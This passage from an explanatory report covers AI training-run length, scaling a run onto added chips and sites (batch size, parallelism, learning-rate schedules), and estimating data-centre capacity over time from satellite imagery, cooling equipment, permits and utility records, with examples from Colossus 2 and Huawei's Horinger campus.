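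This calculation leaves out growing budgets because Epoch AI believes that developers can add new chips during a run. It uses the older formula, which then ignores budgets entirely, but in the May 2026 equation growing budgets still matter because they make the late part of the run larger. With the same rates for methods and hardware and the 2022 rate for budgets, that equation gives between six and seven months. Both calculations assume that the method stays fixed, and a developer that can update its method during the run has less reason to keep the run short.

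If training times stop growing, compute will grow more slowly unless developers use more chips. Epoch AI expects developers could respond by building clusters faster or spreading a run over several sites.

Developers probably don't choose run lengths this way. The student who tested the model in 2023 found enough information on 95 of 746 training runs. The longest lasted 4,320 hours, or six months, which exceeded the model's strictest limit at the time, 5.4 months, but none of the others. But the data did not support the reasoning behind the limits. Developers used chips that were two and a half years old on average. If they were trading run length against hardware quality, longer runs should have used worse hardware than shorter runs from the same year, but in almost every year they did not. People associated with EleutherAI told the student that researchers mostly don't plan around future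 hardware, because they can't predict it. The student was more than 95% confident that the model did not describe past decisions, but still considered its limits plausible.

In a later comment on the test, a member of Epoch AI agreed that developers mostly weigh the improvement from further training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late. The commenter still defended an upper limit of about a year, at least while hardware and methods keep improving at recent rates. They estimated that run lengths were growing by about 30% a year across notable models, a rate at which runs would not reach nine months until around the end of the decade. The 2027 date is based on the faster trend among the largest language models.

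There is little evidence that developers behave as the model describes. The argument against very long runs is sounder, since it requires only that a later start would have produced a better AI model by the same date. For an outsider, a nine-month limit is therefore weak evidence that a particular run did not last ten months.

### Other uses for the first buildings

The student also objected that the model assigns the whole price of the chips to one run, although the company can keep using them afterwards. The company can also use the chips for other work before the run. If it waits until month 6, it has 12 block-months to use for that work, so starting early is worthwhile only if those block-months are more useful for the run.

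Experiments are the most direct alternative use of the first blocks, because they produce the better methods that make waiting worthwhile. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, written by a University of Chicago team, found that the largest past advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who worked on the pretraining of GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." If a company ran 12 block-months of experiments before a final run of 12 block-months, its total compute would be twice that of the final run, within the range of 1.2 to 4 times that Cottier and colleagues found for whole models. A company unsure of its method could reasonably use the first block for tests and start pretraining when the second arrives.

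Another choice is to serve users, which brings in money at once. In May 2026 Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimated that demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply, according to a summary in Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. When capacity is short, using a block for pretraining means lost sales or stricter usage limits. But engineers are getting more out of each chip. The same page puts the growth in capacity for serving AI agents at 4.6 times in a year, against 2.6 times for the underlying compute.

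The company could also train a smaller model first. The early blocks can complete a run of 12 block-months by month 6, and the full cluster can complete another by month 9, using a newer method. The company then has two models trained with equal compute instead of one trained with twice as much, and the first can earn money three months earlier. A smaller pretrained model can still be a good product. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI concentrated on scaling up post-training on a smaller model for GPT-5.

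Nesov argues that a company can use the first blocks of a new site for reinforcement learning on a large model that the whole site will serve once it is complete. The company must already have pretrained the model, perhaps on an older cluster. A very large model runs efficiently only on systems with a lot of memory in each group of closely connected chips, such as Nvidia's 72-GPU racks. The first blocks are too small to serve such a model to all of the company's users, but they may match much of its older hardware in computing power, and that hardware is busy anyway. They can also generate the model's attempts at tasks faster than the older hardware, so more updates fit into a few months.

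Older machines can also work together on a large model. The Chinese company DeepSeek served its V3 model on units of at least 320 GPUs spread over 40 machines, so a shortage of the newest racks may be less of an obstacle than Nesov assumes. How much reinforcement learning a model needs is also uncertain. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimated that, for small models, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rises with the budget, from about 20% for a model of 50 million parameters to 28% at 680 million. If that trend continued to models thousands of times larger, reinforcement learning could occupy several early buildings for months, but the experiments didn't include models anywhere near that size.

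## How a run is moved onto more chips partway through

To add a building to a training run, engineers first stop the run. The training software saves a checkpoint, which holds the model's weights and the optimiser state (running averages of past corrections, used to compute the next one). Before restarting, the engineers decide how to divide the model among the larger set of chips, how much data to process per update and how large to make the updates. A new job then loads the checkpoint on those chips and continues from the same place in the data. Afterwards the engineers watch the loss, which measures the error in the model's predictions. It should continue along its earlier curve, perhaps after a brief rise.

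### Dividing the work among more chips

A large model does not fit in the memory of one chip. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* describes the main ways to divide the work. In tensor parallelism, several chips split each matrix multiplication and exchange results after every one or two multiplications, which requires the fastest links. In pipeline parallelism, each chip holds some of the model's layers and passes its output to the next chip. In data parallelism, several complete copies of the model each process part of the batch and exchange results only once per update. Mixture-of-experts models can also keep their sub-networks on different chips.

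The simplest way to use a new building is to fill it with more copies of the model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on training Llama 3.1-405B, lists one stage of the run on 8,192 GPUs and another on 16,384. In both stages, eight GPUs shared each multiplication and the pipeline had 16 steps, so each copy of the model occupied 128 GPUs. The larger stage therefore had 128 copies instead of 64. Meta kept the batch at 16 million tokens, so each copy processed 16 sequences of text per update instead of 32. Utilisation was 41% in the larger stage and 43% in the smaller one, and the reported speeds imply that training ran about 1.86 times as fast on twice as many chips.

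The software also has to redistribute the checkpoint across the GPUs. Meta divided the optimiser state among the copies of the model to save memory, so doubling the number of copies halves the share that each GPU holds.

An outside estimate of compute can be too high if it assumes the final chip count for the whole run. At the listed speed, 89 days on 16,384 GPUs would give 5.0e25 FLOP, a third more than the 3.8e25 that Meta reported. Time spent on 8,192 GPUs could explain the difference, but so could interruptions, and the totals alone are not enough to separate the two.

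### Why early training needs fewer chips

Each copy of the model needs enough data per update to keep its chips busy. In a pipeline, chips stand idle while the first pieces of a batch enter and the last ones leave. Meta's report gives the ratio of idle to working time as:

idle ratio = (p − 1) / (v × m)

Here p is the number of pipeline steps, v is the number of separate groups of layers at each step, and m is the number of pieces of data each copy receives. With 16 steps and eight groups of layers at each, the ratio is 6% for 32 pieces and 12% for 16. Adding copies without enlarging the batch therefore wastes more time, because each copy receives fewer pieces.

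Enlarging the batch helps only up to a point. A bigger batch gives a more accurate estimate of how the weights should change, but beyond the critical batch size, further data improve the estimate very little. The classic theory, from 2018, relates the data E and the number of updates S that a model needs to reach a given loss:

(E/E_min − 1) × (S/S_min − 1) = 1

E_min and S_min are the least data and the fewest updates that could be enough, and the critical batch size is E_min/S_min. A run at that batch size uses twice the minimum data and twice the minimum number of updates. If the company makes the batch four times as large and uses four times as many chips, the run needs 2.5 times as much data and takes 62.5% as long.

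At the start of training the critical batch size is tiny, because almost any sample of text shows how to improve the model. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured how it grows in two open models, OLMo 1B and 7B. They continued training from checkpoints at different points in each run, using several batch sizes for 2 billion tokens each, to find the largest batch that did not noticeably worsen the loss. The critical size started near zero, rose quickly and levelled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens, or 16.8 million tokens. The curve was similar for both models.

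They then trained a 1B model on 608 billion tokens, doubling the batch size after 168 billion and again after 503 billion. Including a short final phase, this model needed 43% fewer updates than one trained with the small batch throughout, and its loss was slightly lower. A third model, which used the largest batch from the start, needed 75% fewer updates than the small-batch model. Its final loss was only 0.007 higher than the growing-batch model's, so starting with too large a batch did little harm, at least at this scale.

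Meta also raised the batch size for Llama 3.1-405B from 4 million tokens to 8 million, and then to 16 million after 2.87 trillion tokens of training. It said it started with a smaller batch to keep training stable.

A batch of 16 million tokens is too small for a much larger cluster. If 100,000 GPUs were laid out as Meta's were, they would hold 781 copies of the model, and each copy would process fewer than three sequences per update. The developer could use a larger batch (DeepSeek's V3 went up to 63 million tokens) or spread each copy over more chips. Racks that link 72 GPUs closely make it easier to spread out each copy, which helps early in a run, when the batch has to be small.

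It is unclear whether the critical batch size stops growing. Zhou, Huang and colleagues found in *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) that the classic theory fails when the learning rate stays constant for most of the run, as it now often does. Smaller batches were more data-efficient at first, but larger ones became more efficient once the loss fell below a certain level. The best batch size kept rising as the loss fell. In a test on models from the Qwen3 family, a batch that grew from 2 to 6 million tokens gave a lower loss than a fixed batch of 4 million. These batches are small compared with those in the largest runs.

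Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* uses a result from Bergsma and colleagues (2025), who compared whole runs of different lengths and found that the critical batch size grows with roughly the square root of the training data. If the same held within a run, the critical batch size would grow roughly in proportion to the number of chips in a cluster whose capacity rises steadily from zero. The total data such a cluster has processed grows with the square of time, so its number of chips also grows with the square root of the data. The levelling-off that Merrill and colleagues measured is a reason to doubt that this match would last for a whole run.

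### What happened when Apertus doubled its chips

Swiss researchers trained Apertus, a pair of open models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, on a national supercomputer called Alps. Each model trained on 15 trillion tokens, and partway through each run the team doubled the number of machines and the batch size at the same time. According to *Apertus* (2025), the smaller model's batch size went from 4.2 to 8.4 million tokens after 8 trillion tokens of training, and the larger model's went from 8.4 to 16.8 million after 4.4 trillion.

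The Apertus team left the learning rate unchanged when it enlarged the batch. Merrill and colleagues instead multiplied the rate by the square root of two whenever they doubled the batch, a common rule for the Adam family of optimisers. Keeping the rate constant has an effect similar to lowering it, because the larger batch makes each update less noisy, and developers often want a lower rate late in a run anyway. With either approach, the optimiser state has to adjust to the new batch, and Merrill and colleagues expected a brief spike in the loss. The Apertus runs had no major spikes after the change. Their loss did jump when the team changed the data, because some kinds of text are harder to predict than others, so someone reading a loss curve has to know about both changes.

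The extra machines came from other parts of Alps, which was already complete, so the runs test the move to more chips without the delays of construction. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) shows the 70B model running on 2,048 GPUs and describes work at up to 4,096, so the team probably moved the run from 2,048 GPUs to 4,096. At the 723 tokens per second per GPU that the team measured, the first 4.4 trillion tokens would take 34 days on 2,048 GPUs and the other 10.6 trillion would take 41 days on 4,096. The whole run would take 76 days, compared with 117 without the doubling. The real run took about three months, including interruptions and slow periods.

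To get a job running on 4,096 GPUs, the engineers had to regroup the layers in the pipeline and fix a delay in computing some of the gradients (the corrections to the weights), which had destabilised training at large scale. They also had to install a newer version of Nvidia's compiler, because a fault in the old one made jobs crash on starting. The risk of a crash rose with the number of GPUs until nearly every large launch failed. A company adding a building could first encounter similar faults when it tries to restart its most important run.

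Routine failures set the run back less, because the software saved a checkpoint every 250 updates while training continued. With the larger batch on 4,096 GPUs, that is about every 24 minutes, so a crash would usually set the run back less than half an hour, plus the time to restart.

The extra chips were also slightly less productive. Coles and colleagues measured about 80% efficiency at 4,096 GPUs, in tests that started from 32 and held the batch size constant. For the successor models, *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports about 90% when going from 256 to 512 machines, so twice the hardware did 1.8 times the work.

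These losses hardly change the case for starting early. Suppose that each doubling of the cluster in the four-block example reduces efficiency by 10%. The staged run then completes about 20.4 block-months instead of 24, and the run that waits completes 9.7 instead of 12. The run that waits loses a larger share because it does all its work at the least efficient size. If each of the staged run's three expansions also stopped every chip for two days, the staged run would lose at most another 0.6 block-months.

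The Apertus team had more trouble changing the number format than changing the number of chips. The team tried FP8 in the later stages of training, which raised throughput by about 26%. After roughly 300 billion tokens the loss rose sharply, and the team returned to an earlier checkpoint and to BF16. Training the 70B model on 300 billion tokens would take about a day with 4,096 GPUs.

### Leaving the end date open

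A company that doesn't know when its later buildings will open can't know in advance how many tokens it will process. This is a problem with the older cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate along a smooth curve to a minimum at a planned final update. If more chips arrive than expected and the company wants to train past that update, the learning rate is already very low, and raising it again disturbs the model.

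Many developers now use a warmup-stable-decay schedule, in which the learning rate rises briefly, stays constant for most of the run and falls only at the end. The Apertus team held the rate steady until 13.5 trillion tokens, then lowered it to a tenth of its peak over the last 1.5 trillion. The team had planned about 9 trillion tokens and could extend the run without changing the schedule. In its tests on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, this schedule did at least as well as a cosine schedule.

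If the staged run in the four-block example also spent its last tenth on the decay, that phase would take 2.4 block-months, or about 18 days on the full cluster. The company could therefore wait to set the end date until less than three weeks before the finish. It could also decay a copy of an earlier checkpoint to get a usable model for testing while the main run continued at the steady rate. If the later buildings were not completed, it could start the decay early and finish with a shorter run.

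The final decay may not be necessary. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of open models with up to 375 billion parameters. For all but the smallest model, the developers kept the learning rate at its peak to the end of pretraining and averaged the last few checkpoints instead. The decay also made little visible difference for the 70B Apertus model, but the team suspected that the model's peak learning rate had been too low, so this is weak evidence that the decay is unnecessary.

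### Choosing the model's size in advance

Developers can leave a run's end date open, but they can't easily change the number of parameters once training starts. OpenAI altered a partly trained network during the ten-month run of OpenAI Five, but then retrained from scratch in much less time, so planning on such changes seems unwise.

The company therefore has to choose the model's size based on the compute it expects to have by the end of the run. Meta trained small models with different compute budgets, found the best size for each and extended the trend to its budget of 3.8e25 FLOP. This gave 402 billion parameters trained on 16.55 trillion tokens, and Meta chose 405 billion. In its formula, the best number of tokens grows as compute to the power of 0.53. Since compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, the best number of parameters grows as compute to the power of about 0.47.

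The formula also shows what happens if later blocks never arrive. Suppose the company in the example chooses a model for 24 block-months, but only two blocks are built. By month 9 it has 16 block-months, and the model is about 21% larger than the best size for that compute. If only the first block is built, it has 9 block-months by then and a model that is almost 60% too large and has been trained on only 37.5% of its planned tokens. In either case, the company can release the undertrained model or keep training until it reaches 24 block-months, which would take until month 13 with two blocks and month 24 with one.

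Meta found that the loss changes little for model sizes close to the best one, and even less as compute grows. A model that is 21% too large should therefore lose little quality, though each answer will take more compute. A model that is somewhat too small takes less compute to run and can use additional training compute by training on more tokens. A company that doubts its construction schedule therefore has good reason to choose a smaller model than its full plan implies.

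### Adding faster chips

When every copy of the model must finish its share of the batch before the next update, the slowest chips limit the speed of the whole run. If the fourth block in the example has chips 2.5 times as fast as those in the other blocks but receives an equal share of the data, it finishes early and waits. To use its full speed, the software has to give the new block about 45% of each batch and each older block about 18%. Epoch AI describes the same solution for sites of unequal capacity, giving each site data in proportion to its computing power.

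It is easiest to keep each copy of the model on one type of chip, so that fast and slow chips exchange results only once per update. The company must also choose a number format that all the chips support, which may rule out the newest chips' fastest mode. It is often simpler to leave the older chips out of the run. Alps also contains older Nvidia A100s, which the Apertus project used mainly to prepare data and test models while it ran pretraining on the newer chips.

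### Adding a second site

Because copies of the model communicate only once per update, they can also be in different places. Even within one building, Meta's network had only a seventh of the full bandwidth between groups of 3,072 GPUs, so its engineers arranged the work to limit traffic between groups. Google split Gemini 2.5's training across several nearby data-centre buildings, and Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model between two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart, according to Epoch AI.

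Distance itself adds little delay. A signal in optical fibre takes about 5 microseconds per kilometre, or 5 milliseconds for 1,000 kilometres, while each update of a large model can take several seconds. Bandwidth is a bigger problem, since the sites have to exchange a correction for every parameter. At 16 bits each, and if the exchange may add at most 5% to the length of an update, the link needs roughly:

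bits per second = 16 × parameters / (0.05 × seconds per update)

If a model with 2 trillion total parameters trains on 30 trillion tokens in 100 days, using batches of 16.8 million tokens, each update takes 4.8 seconds and the link between sites needs about 130 terabits per second. With batches of 135 million tokens, the size that the square-root rule in Epoch AI's article implies for this much data, each update takes 39 seconds and the link needs about 16 terabits per second. A second site is therefore easier to add late in a run, after the batch has grown. In Epoch AI's design, one pair of fibres carries about 51 terabits per second, so the larger batch would need one pair and the smaller batch three. An ordinary business internet connection of 10 gigabits per second would be far too slow for either.

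Laying the fibre is cheap compared with constructing the data centres. At Epoch AI's price of $53,000 per kilometre, a 1,000-kilometre route would cost $53 million to install, about as much as building 4.4 megawatts of data-centre capacity. Epoch AI also considered a far larger run, which would train a 72-trillion-parameter model using 10 gigawatts of power at 23 sites along 4,800 kilometres of fibre. That run would need links of 6,000 terabits per second, but the network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of constructing the data centres.

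The harder problems are getting permits for a long fibre route, dealing with additional points of failure, and coordinating checkpoints and schedules across sites. For these reasons, Epoch AI expects companies to prefer a single campus and to use widely separated sites mainly for clusters above 10 gigawatts. A company whose next building is late could still link to a finished site elsewhere, but only if it had arranged the fibre well before it needed the chips.

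## Estimating a site's capacity over time from construction and power records

A training run can expand into a new building only once that building has power, cooling and working chips. To judge whether a run could have expanded this way, an outsider needs to know how much of the site was working each month. The chips are indoors, but most of the equipment that powers and cools them is outside, and companies need permits for much of it.

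The estimator first finds the site and dates each building from satellite images, then counts the cooling equipment, uses the count to estimate IT power, and compares that estimate with permits, utility statements and company claims. This produces a table of capacity by month, with a range for each figure. Epoch AI publishes its version of this method, while SemiAnalysis sells access to a similar model.

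### Finding the site

Companies announce many of their largest sites, and Epoch AI finds others through news reports, commercial databases and social media. Sometimes it starts with only the name of a county. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI searched satellite images of the area, found a large patch of newly cleared land and recognised buildings like those at an Amazon campus in Indiana. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data centre in New Albany, Ohio, it found Amazon and Microsoft sites it had not known about.

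From above, an AI data centre looks like a warehouse surrounded by machinery. Cooling units stand beside the building or on its roof, backup generators line its walls, and there is usually a substation nearby. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a guide from the Federation of American Scientists, explains how to recognise each of these. A large building with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably an ordinary warehouse. The equipment varies by country and company. For example, substations in the United Arab Emirates may be indoors because of the heat. A substation next to a data centre may also supply somebody else.

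This search misses many sites. Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 45% of the world's AI computing capacity on 6 November 2026, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 78%. A laboratory could therefore be training a model at a site not in the database. The database also groups buildings within roughly 10 kilometres of each other into one site, and Epoch AI notes that these buildings are not necessarily networked together, so a site's total capacity can be larger than that of any single cluster there.

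### Dating each building

Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites are available about every three days, weather permitting. Each pixel covers ten metres, which is enough to see cleared land or a new roof. Counting fans requires commercial images with pixels of 30 centimetres or less. These come at irregular intervals, and each can cost hundreds to several thousand dollars.

FAS lists the construction steps to look for: site clearing, the layout of the data hall, foundations, steel frame, roof, cladding, cooling and substations, and finally commissioning. An image of the foundations may show where the rows of racks will go, which the roof later hides.

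These images can show that an announcement was too optimistic. In October 2024 the company Khazna announced that it had broken ground on a 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and an image from the day before supports this. On 21 April 2025 it announced that the steel structures were complete. But an image from 3 April shows that the foundations were unfinished, and FAS found the steel nearing completion only around August. Khazna might have meant something else by "steel structures". By then it had also changed its schedule, from operation in the third quarter of 2025 to completion of a first phase in December 2026.

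Epoch AI records when construction started, when the site first operated and when its facility power reached one gigawatt. It dates first operation from documents that indicate a live electrical load, or from images of a finished building with cooling and power equipment. By default, it assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after the roof is on, which allows time to finish the interior, install racks and connect the network. If the cooling or power equipment is still missing by then, Epoch AI postpones the date until it has evidence of both.

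The default is only an average, so Epoch AI also looks for signs of activity. On 24 March 2026, Buildings 3 and 4 at Abilene looked complete, and the completion date for Building 4 in a regulatory filing had passed. But fewer cars were parked beside them than beside the first two buildings, so Epoch AI counted only the first two as operational, with 206 megawatts of IT power and 288 megawatts of facility power. Counting all four would have doubled the estimate. Parked cars are weak evidence that a building is operating, because they may belong to workers who are still installing servers.

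### From fans to megawatts

Almost all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, so a building's cooling equipment gives a rough measure of the power its computers can use. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model estimates how much heat a unit can remove from its type, the number and diameter of its fans, and the floor space it takes up. Epoch AI then calculates:

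IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling equipment also removes. Total cooling capacity therefore lies between IT power and facility power.

A Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model uses these figures to estimate 210.5 megawatts of cooling. A permit for the building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute. An industry convention equates three gallons per minute with 4,396 watts of cooling, so the flow in the permit converts to 211.7 megawatts, less than 1% above the estimate.

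The estimator has to identify the type of cooling correctly before using the model. Cooling towers, which evaporate water, have a few large fans. Air-cooled chillers are boxes with many small fans; each unit at Abilene has 24. Epoch AI's cooling-tower model gave 1.5 gigawatts for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, which was unrealistic for a building of that size, because the units were actually air-cooled condensers. The model does not cover Amazon's standard data centres, which have no obvious fans outside, though one can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips.

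Even for a unit of the right type, the specifications suggest that the real capacity could be half or twice the estimate, depending on settings such as fan speed. In practice, the estimates have been closer. They were nearly perfect in the two cases where Epoch AI obtained the true cooling capacity. Where it could only compare against another figure, such as an estimate from the number of chips, the model gave between 77% and 118% of that figure. But Epoch AI had adjusted the model using the same comparison data, so errors at new sites may be larger. It expects 80% of its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, or roughly 140 to 280 megawatts for a site estimated at 200.

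Errors in building estimates may not average out when the buildings are added up. If every building uses the same chiller and the model overstates that chiller's capacity by 20%, the estimate for the whole campus is 20% too high. This affects the estimate of a staged run's total compute more than the estimate of how that compute was spread over time. The error is the same 20% in every month, so the share of the campus that was ready in a given month doesn't change.

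If the number of chips is known, Epoch AI can calculate IT power without the cooling model:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

The factor of 1.14 covers IT equipment outside the AI servers. Epoch AI trusts this method more but can use it less often, because operators seldom disclose how many chips they have installed.

### What permits and utilities add

An air-quality permit usually lists the number of backup generators and the capacity of each. Operators often install enough backup to run the whole data centre at its peak, and the total capacity is then a rough upper limit on the facility's power. But at the largest AI sites, it is increasingly common for backup capacity to be much lower than peak power. Applications for gas turbines can be more informative because they often include blueprints and the number of planned buildings.

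Permits are among the most reliable sources about future plans, but a permit for eight buildings is no evidence that any of them is finished. Plans also change. Epoch AI reports that Microsoft paused construction of Fairwater's second phase in January 2025.

Companies also sometimes install more equipment than their permits allow. According to FAS, xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at its first Colossus site in Memphis, but aerial photographs from spring 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra turbines, and in July it received approval for 15 permanent ones. A satellite image from October showed 12. An estimate based on the permit alone would have missed more than half of the turbines there in the spring.

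Grid records are better for dating an increase in power. In July 2024 the local utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water, published a satellite image of Colossus on which it had marked an existing 8-megawatt substation and a planned one of 150 megawatts. In May 2025 it announced that xAI was receiving 150 megawatts, 142 of them through the new substation, and that it expected to supply another 150 that autumn. FAS had independently identified a third substation about as large as the new one, and inferred that it could also supply about 150 megawatts. Grid capacity therefore rose from 8 megawatts to 150 and, on the utility's schedule, was due to reach 300. These figures exclude the turbines, and a site with its own generators may already have been running for months when its grid supply increases.

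Estimates from different kinds of evidence rarely match exactly. For Abilene, Epoch AI has six estimates of facility power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts. Some come from direct reports of power capacity, others from the cooling and chip models. Epoch's preferred value of 147 megawatts gives 1,176 megawatts for eight buildings, and the highest estimate would give 1,520.

### Colossus 2 in August 2025

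xAI began its second Memphis site, Colossus 2, on 7 March 2025, when it acquired a warehouse of a million square feet. By 22 August, Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*, their report for SemiAnalysis, counted 119 air-cooled chillers there. They estimated that these provided about 200 megawatts of cooling, enough for about 110,000 GB200s. According to them, Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI had needed 15 months to build as much, so a default based on typical construction times would have been misleading.

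Dividing 200 megawatts among 119 chillers gives about 1.7 megawatts each. Dividing it among 110,000 GB200s gives 1.8 kilowatts each, or 131 kilowatts for a rack of 72. The 1.8 kilowatts has to cover the chip and its share of the network and other server parts. That makes sense only if "GB200" means a single GPU, because a superchip with two GPUs would leave just 0.9 kilowatts for each GPU.

Epoch AI's figures for Abilene imply slightly more power per chip, about 2 kilowatts, based on roughly 100,000 chips and 206 megawatts of IT power in the two buildings operating in March 2026. At that rate, 200 megawatts of cooling at Colossus 2 could support at most about 100,000 chips. The difference from 110,000 is small compared with the uncertainty in the cooling. If the IT power could be a factor of 1.4 above or below 200 megawatts, the number of chips could be from about 70,000 to 140,000.

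Jacobs reports in *A new map reveals the true scale of America's AI data center* that Epoch AI cited Elon Musk, the head of xAI, as saying that 110,000 GB200s were operational at the site. SemiAnalysis gives the same number, although the two figures may not be independent.

The power supply was harder to find. The August image showed neither a substation nor turbines at the site. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues traced the electricity to a former power plant across the state border in Southaven, Mississippi, where regulators had let xAI run turbines for up to 12 months without a permit. A search of Tennessee's turbine permits would have found nothing for this site, and a search of Mississippi's could have found nothing until after the turbines were running.

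When the SemiAnalysis report came out in September, seven 35-megawatt turbines were running in Southaven, for a total of 245 megawatts. If Colossus 2 had no other power supply and a peak PUE of 1.4, this would support 175 megawatts of IT power, enough for somewhat under 90,000 chips at 2 kilowatts each. This suggests a slightly smaller working site than the chillers do.

Neither calculation gives the number of chips running in August 2025. Musk posted a picture of some installed racks in July, but Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues wrote in September that xAI still had to raise money for the GPUs that would fill the site. They expected the site to be fully training large models by early 2026. A capacity table should therefore list up to 200 megawatts of cooling for August 2025 and mark the number of working chips as unknown.

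Musk later announced that Colossus 2 had reached one gigawatt. But an Epoch AI image showed only 350 megawatts of cooling, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. At 2 kilowatts each, the site's advertised 550,000 Nvidia chips would need about 1,100 megawatts of IT power, and 350 megawatts would support at most about 175,000 chips. As with Khazna's steel frame, the announcement described a later stage of construction than the image showed.

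Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts of IT power in November 2026, but an Epoch AI overview page gives 1,246. The extra 300 megawatts could be newly opened capacity or a revised estimate of existing equipment. In a monthly table, new capacity changes only the latest month, while a revision may change all the earlier ones. The estimator should therefore record the date of each estimate as well as the month it describes.

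### Can power meters or thermal images show use?

Counting a building's chillers gives the amount of computing equipment it could cool. Power meter readings would better indicate how much equipment is in use. If a utility published these readings frequently, a sudden and lasting increase could reveal when a new building began operating, perhaps to within days.

A power reading can have several explanations. A site that draws 75% of its capacity might have only three-quarters of its chips installed, all working at full power, or it might have all of them installed but busy only part of the time. A grid meter would also not measure power from on-site turbines, and a meter on the building would record the power used for pretraining, reinforcement learning and serving users as one total.

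Statements about power often sound like measurements of consumption when they are not. The Memphis utility's 150 megawatts is a round figure that matches the planned supply, so it may be an allocation rather than a measurement. Jacobs writes that Meta's Prometheus "draws roughly 691 megawatts", but Epoch AI estimates capacity. Someone who treated such a figure as measured consumption would wrongly conclude that the whole site was busy.

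Thermal cameras can detect heat from a working building, and Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images and video from drones to find out when a data centre is operational. FAS suggests further research on satellite thermal imaging, which could show heat from roofs, chillers and substations. HotSat-2, a commercial thermal satellite launched on 30 March 2026, can distinguish details down to 3.5 metres, which should be enough to tell a warm building from a cold one. One pixel would cover much of a large cooling-tower fan like those in Omaha, but several of the small fans on an air-cooled chiller.

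Estimating a site's power consumption from thermal images is much harder than detecting that it has started operating. The temperature of a cooling unit also depends on weather and airflow, and a cooling tower removes much of its heat by evaporating water. An analyst would need to compare thermal images with measured power at similar sites before using them to estimate consumption. Without that comparison, the images are more useful for dating the start of operation than for estimating how many chips are running.

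### Horinger, where few permits are public

Outside the United States, most of these records may be unavailable. Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI data centres in China. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), written for Epoch AI, estimates the campus's capacity mainly from satellite images.

The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-storey buildings, but their cooling equipment differs greatly. One building in the North zone had three cooling towers and a few small chillers on its roof, and Cottier and Bye could see no cooling equipment on its neighbour. Racks of modern AI servers need far more cooling than that, so these buildings probably do not contain powerful AI chips, and Cottier and Bye left the whole zone out of their estimate. In the other two zones they found four apparently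 complete buildings with dense cooling, which they estimated at 286 megawatts of IT power.

They also found signs that some of the cooling was running. One image appears to show water vapour above a cooling tower, and in another several fans have coloured "ghosts", which appear because a satellite can record different colours at slightly different moments, and a fan blade moves in between. The Horinger images show that analysts can sometimes see more than vehicles, which FAS considers about the only visible sign of activity at a finished site. Still, the fans would also turn in a partly filled building, so the ghosts do not indicate how many servers are running.

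Epoch AI's database entry for the site, *Huawei Horinger*, allows for empty racks by multiplying the capacity by about 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the Horinger New Area. This reduces 286 megawatts to about 217. Huawei's AI buildings could be fuller or emptier than the district as a whole.

According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, Epoch AI compared its cooling estimate of 286 megawatts with two other figures, 304 megawatts from the substation and 230 from the backup generators. The estimate falls between them, which is reassuring. But if 304 megawatts is the substation's limit for the whole facility, Epoch AI's usual PUE values of 1.2 to 1.4 would leave only 217 to 253 megawatts for IT equipment. That would be enough for the buildings at 76% occupancy but not for all 286 megawatts.

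The remaining step is to estimate when each building opened. For three of them, Epoch AI uses the date of the first image that shows the building in operation, though it could have opened at any time since the previous clear image. On 5 March 2026 there was still a crane over Building 4, and on 12 May its fans were moving. Building 5 was not quite finished on 12 May and was running by 18 August. For Building 2, Epoch AI started from a local government notice of a completion filing around 23 September, added three months for installing servers, and estimated that the building would open on 22 December.

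The table gives the site's IT power at the end of each month, after the reduction for empty racks. The middle column uses Epoch AI's dates. The low end of each range counts only the buildings that images show in operation and divides their estimated power by 1.4. The high end adds any building that could have opened since the last clear evidence that it was not yet open, and multiplies the total by 1.4. The ranges are calculated from Epoch AI's published figures and do not include the uncertainty about occupancy.

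| Months | IT power (MW) | Range (MW) | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| March to May 2025 | 0 | 0–59 | Building 1 structurally complete in February |
| June 2025 to February 2026 | 42 | 30–59 | Fans moving at Building 1 |
| March and April 2026 | 42 | 30–122 | Crane still over Building 4 on 5 March |
| May to July 2026 | 87 | 62–238 | Building 4 running, Building 5 nearly complete |
| August and September 2026 | 170 | 121–238 | Building 5 running |
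| October and November 2026 | 170 | 121–302 | Building 2 complete but possibly still without servers |
| December 2026 | 216 | 121–302 | Building 2 due to open on 22 December |

The ranges are widest while the site is growing. At the end of July 2026, the high end is almost four times the low end. By the end of August, it is about twice the low end, because a new image showed whether Building 5 was running. Another clear image in late July would have reduced that month's uncertainty about as much as a perfect cooling model.

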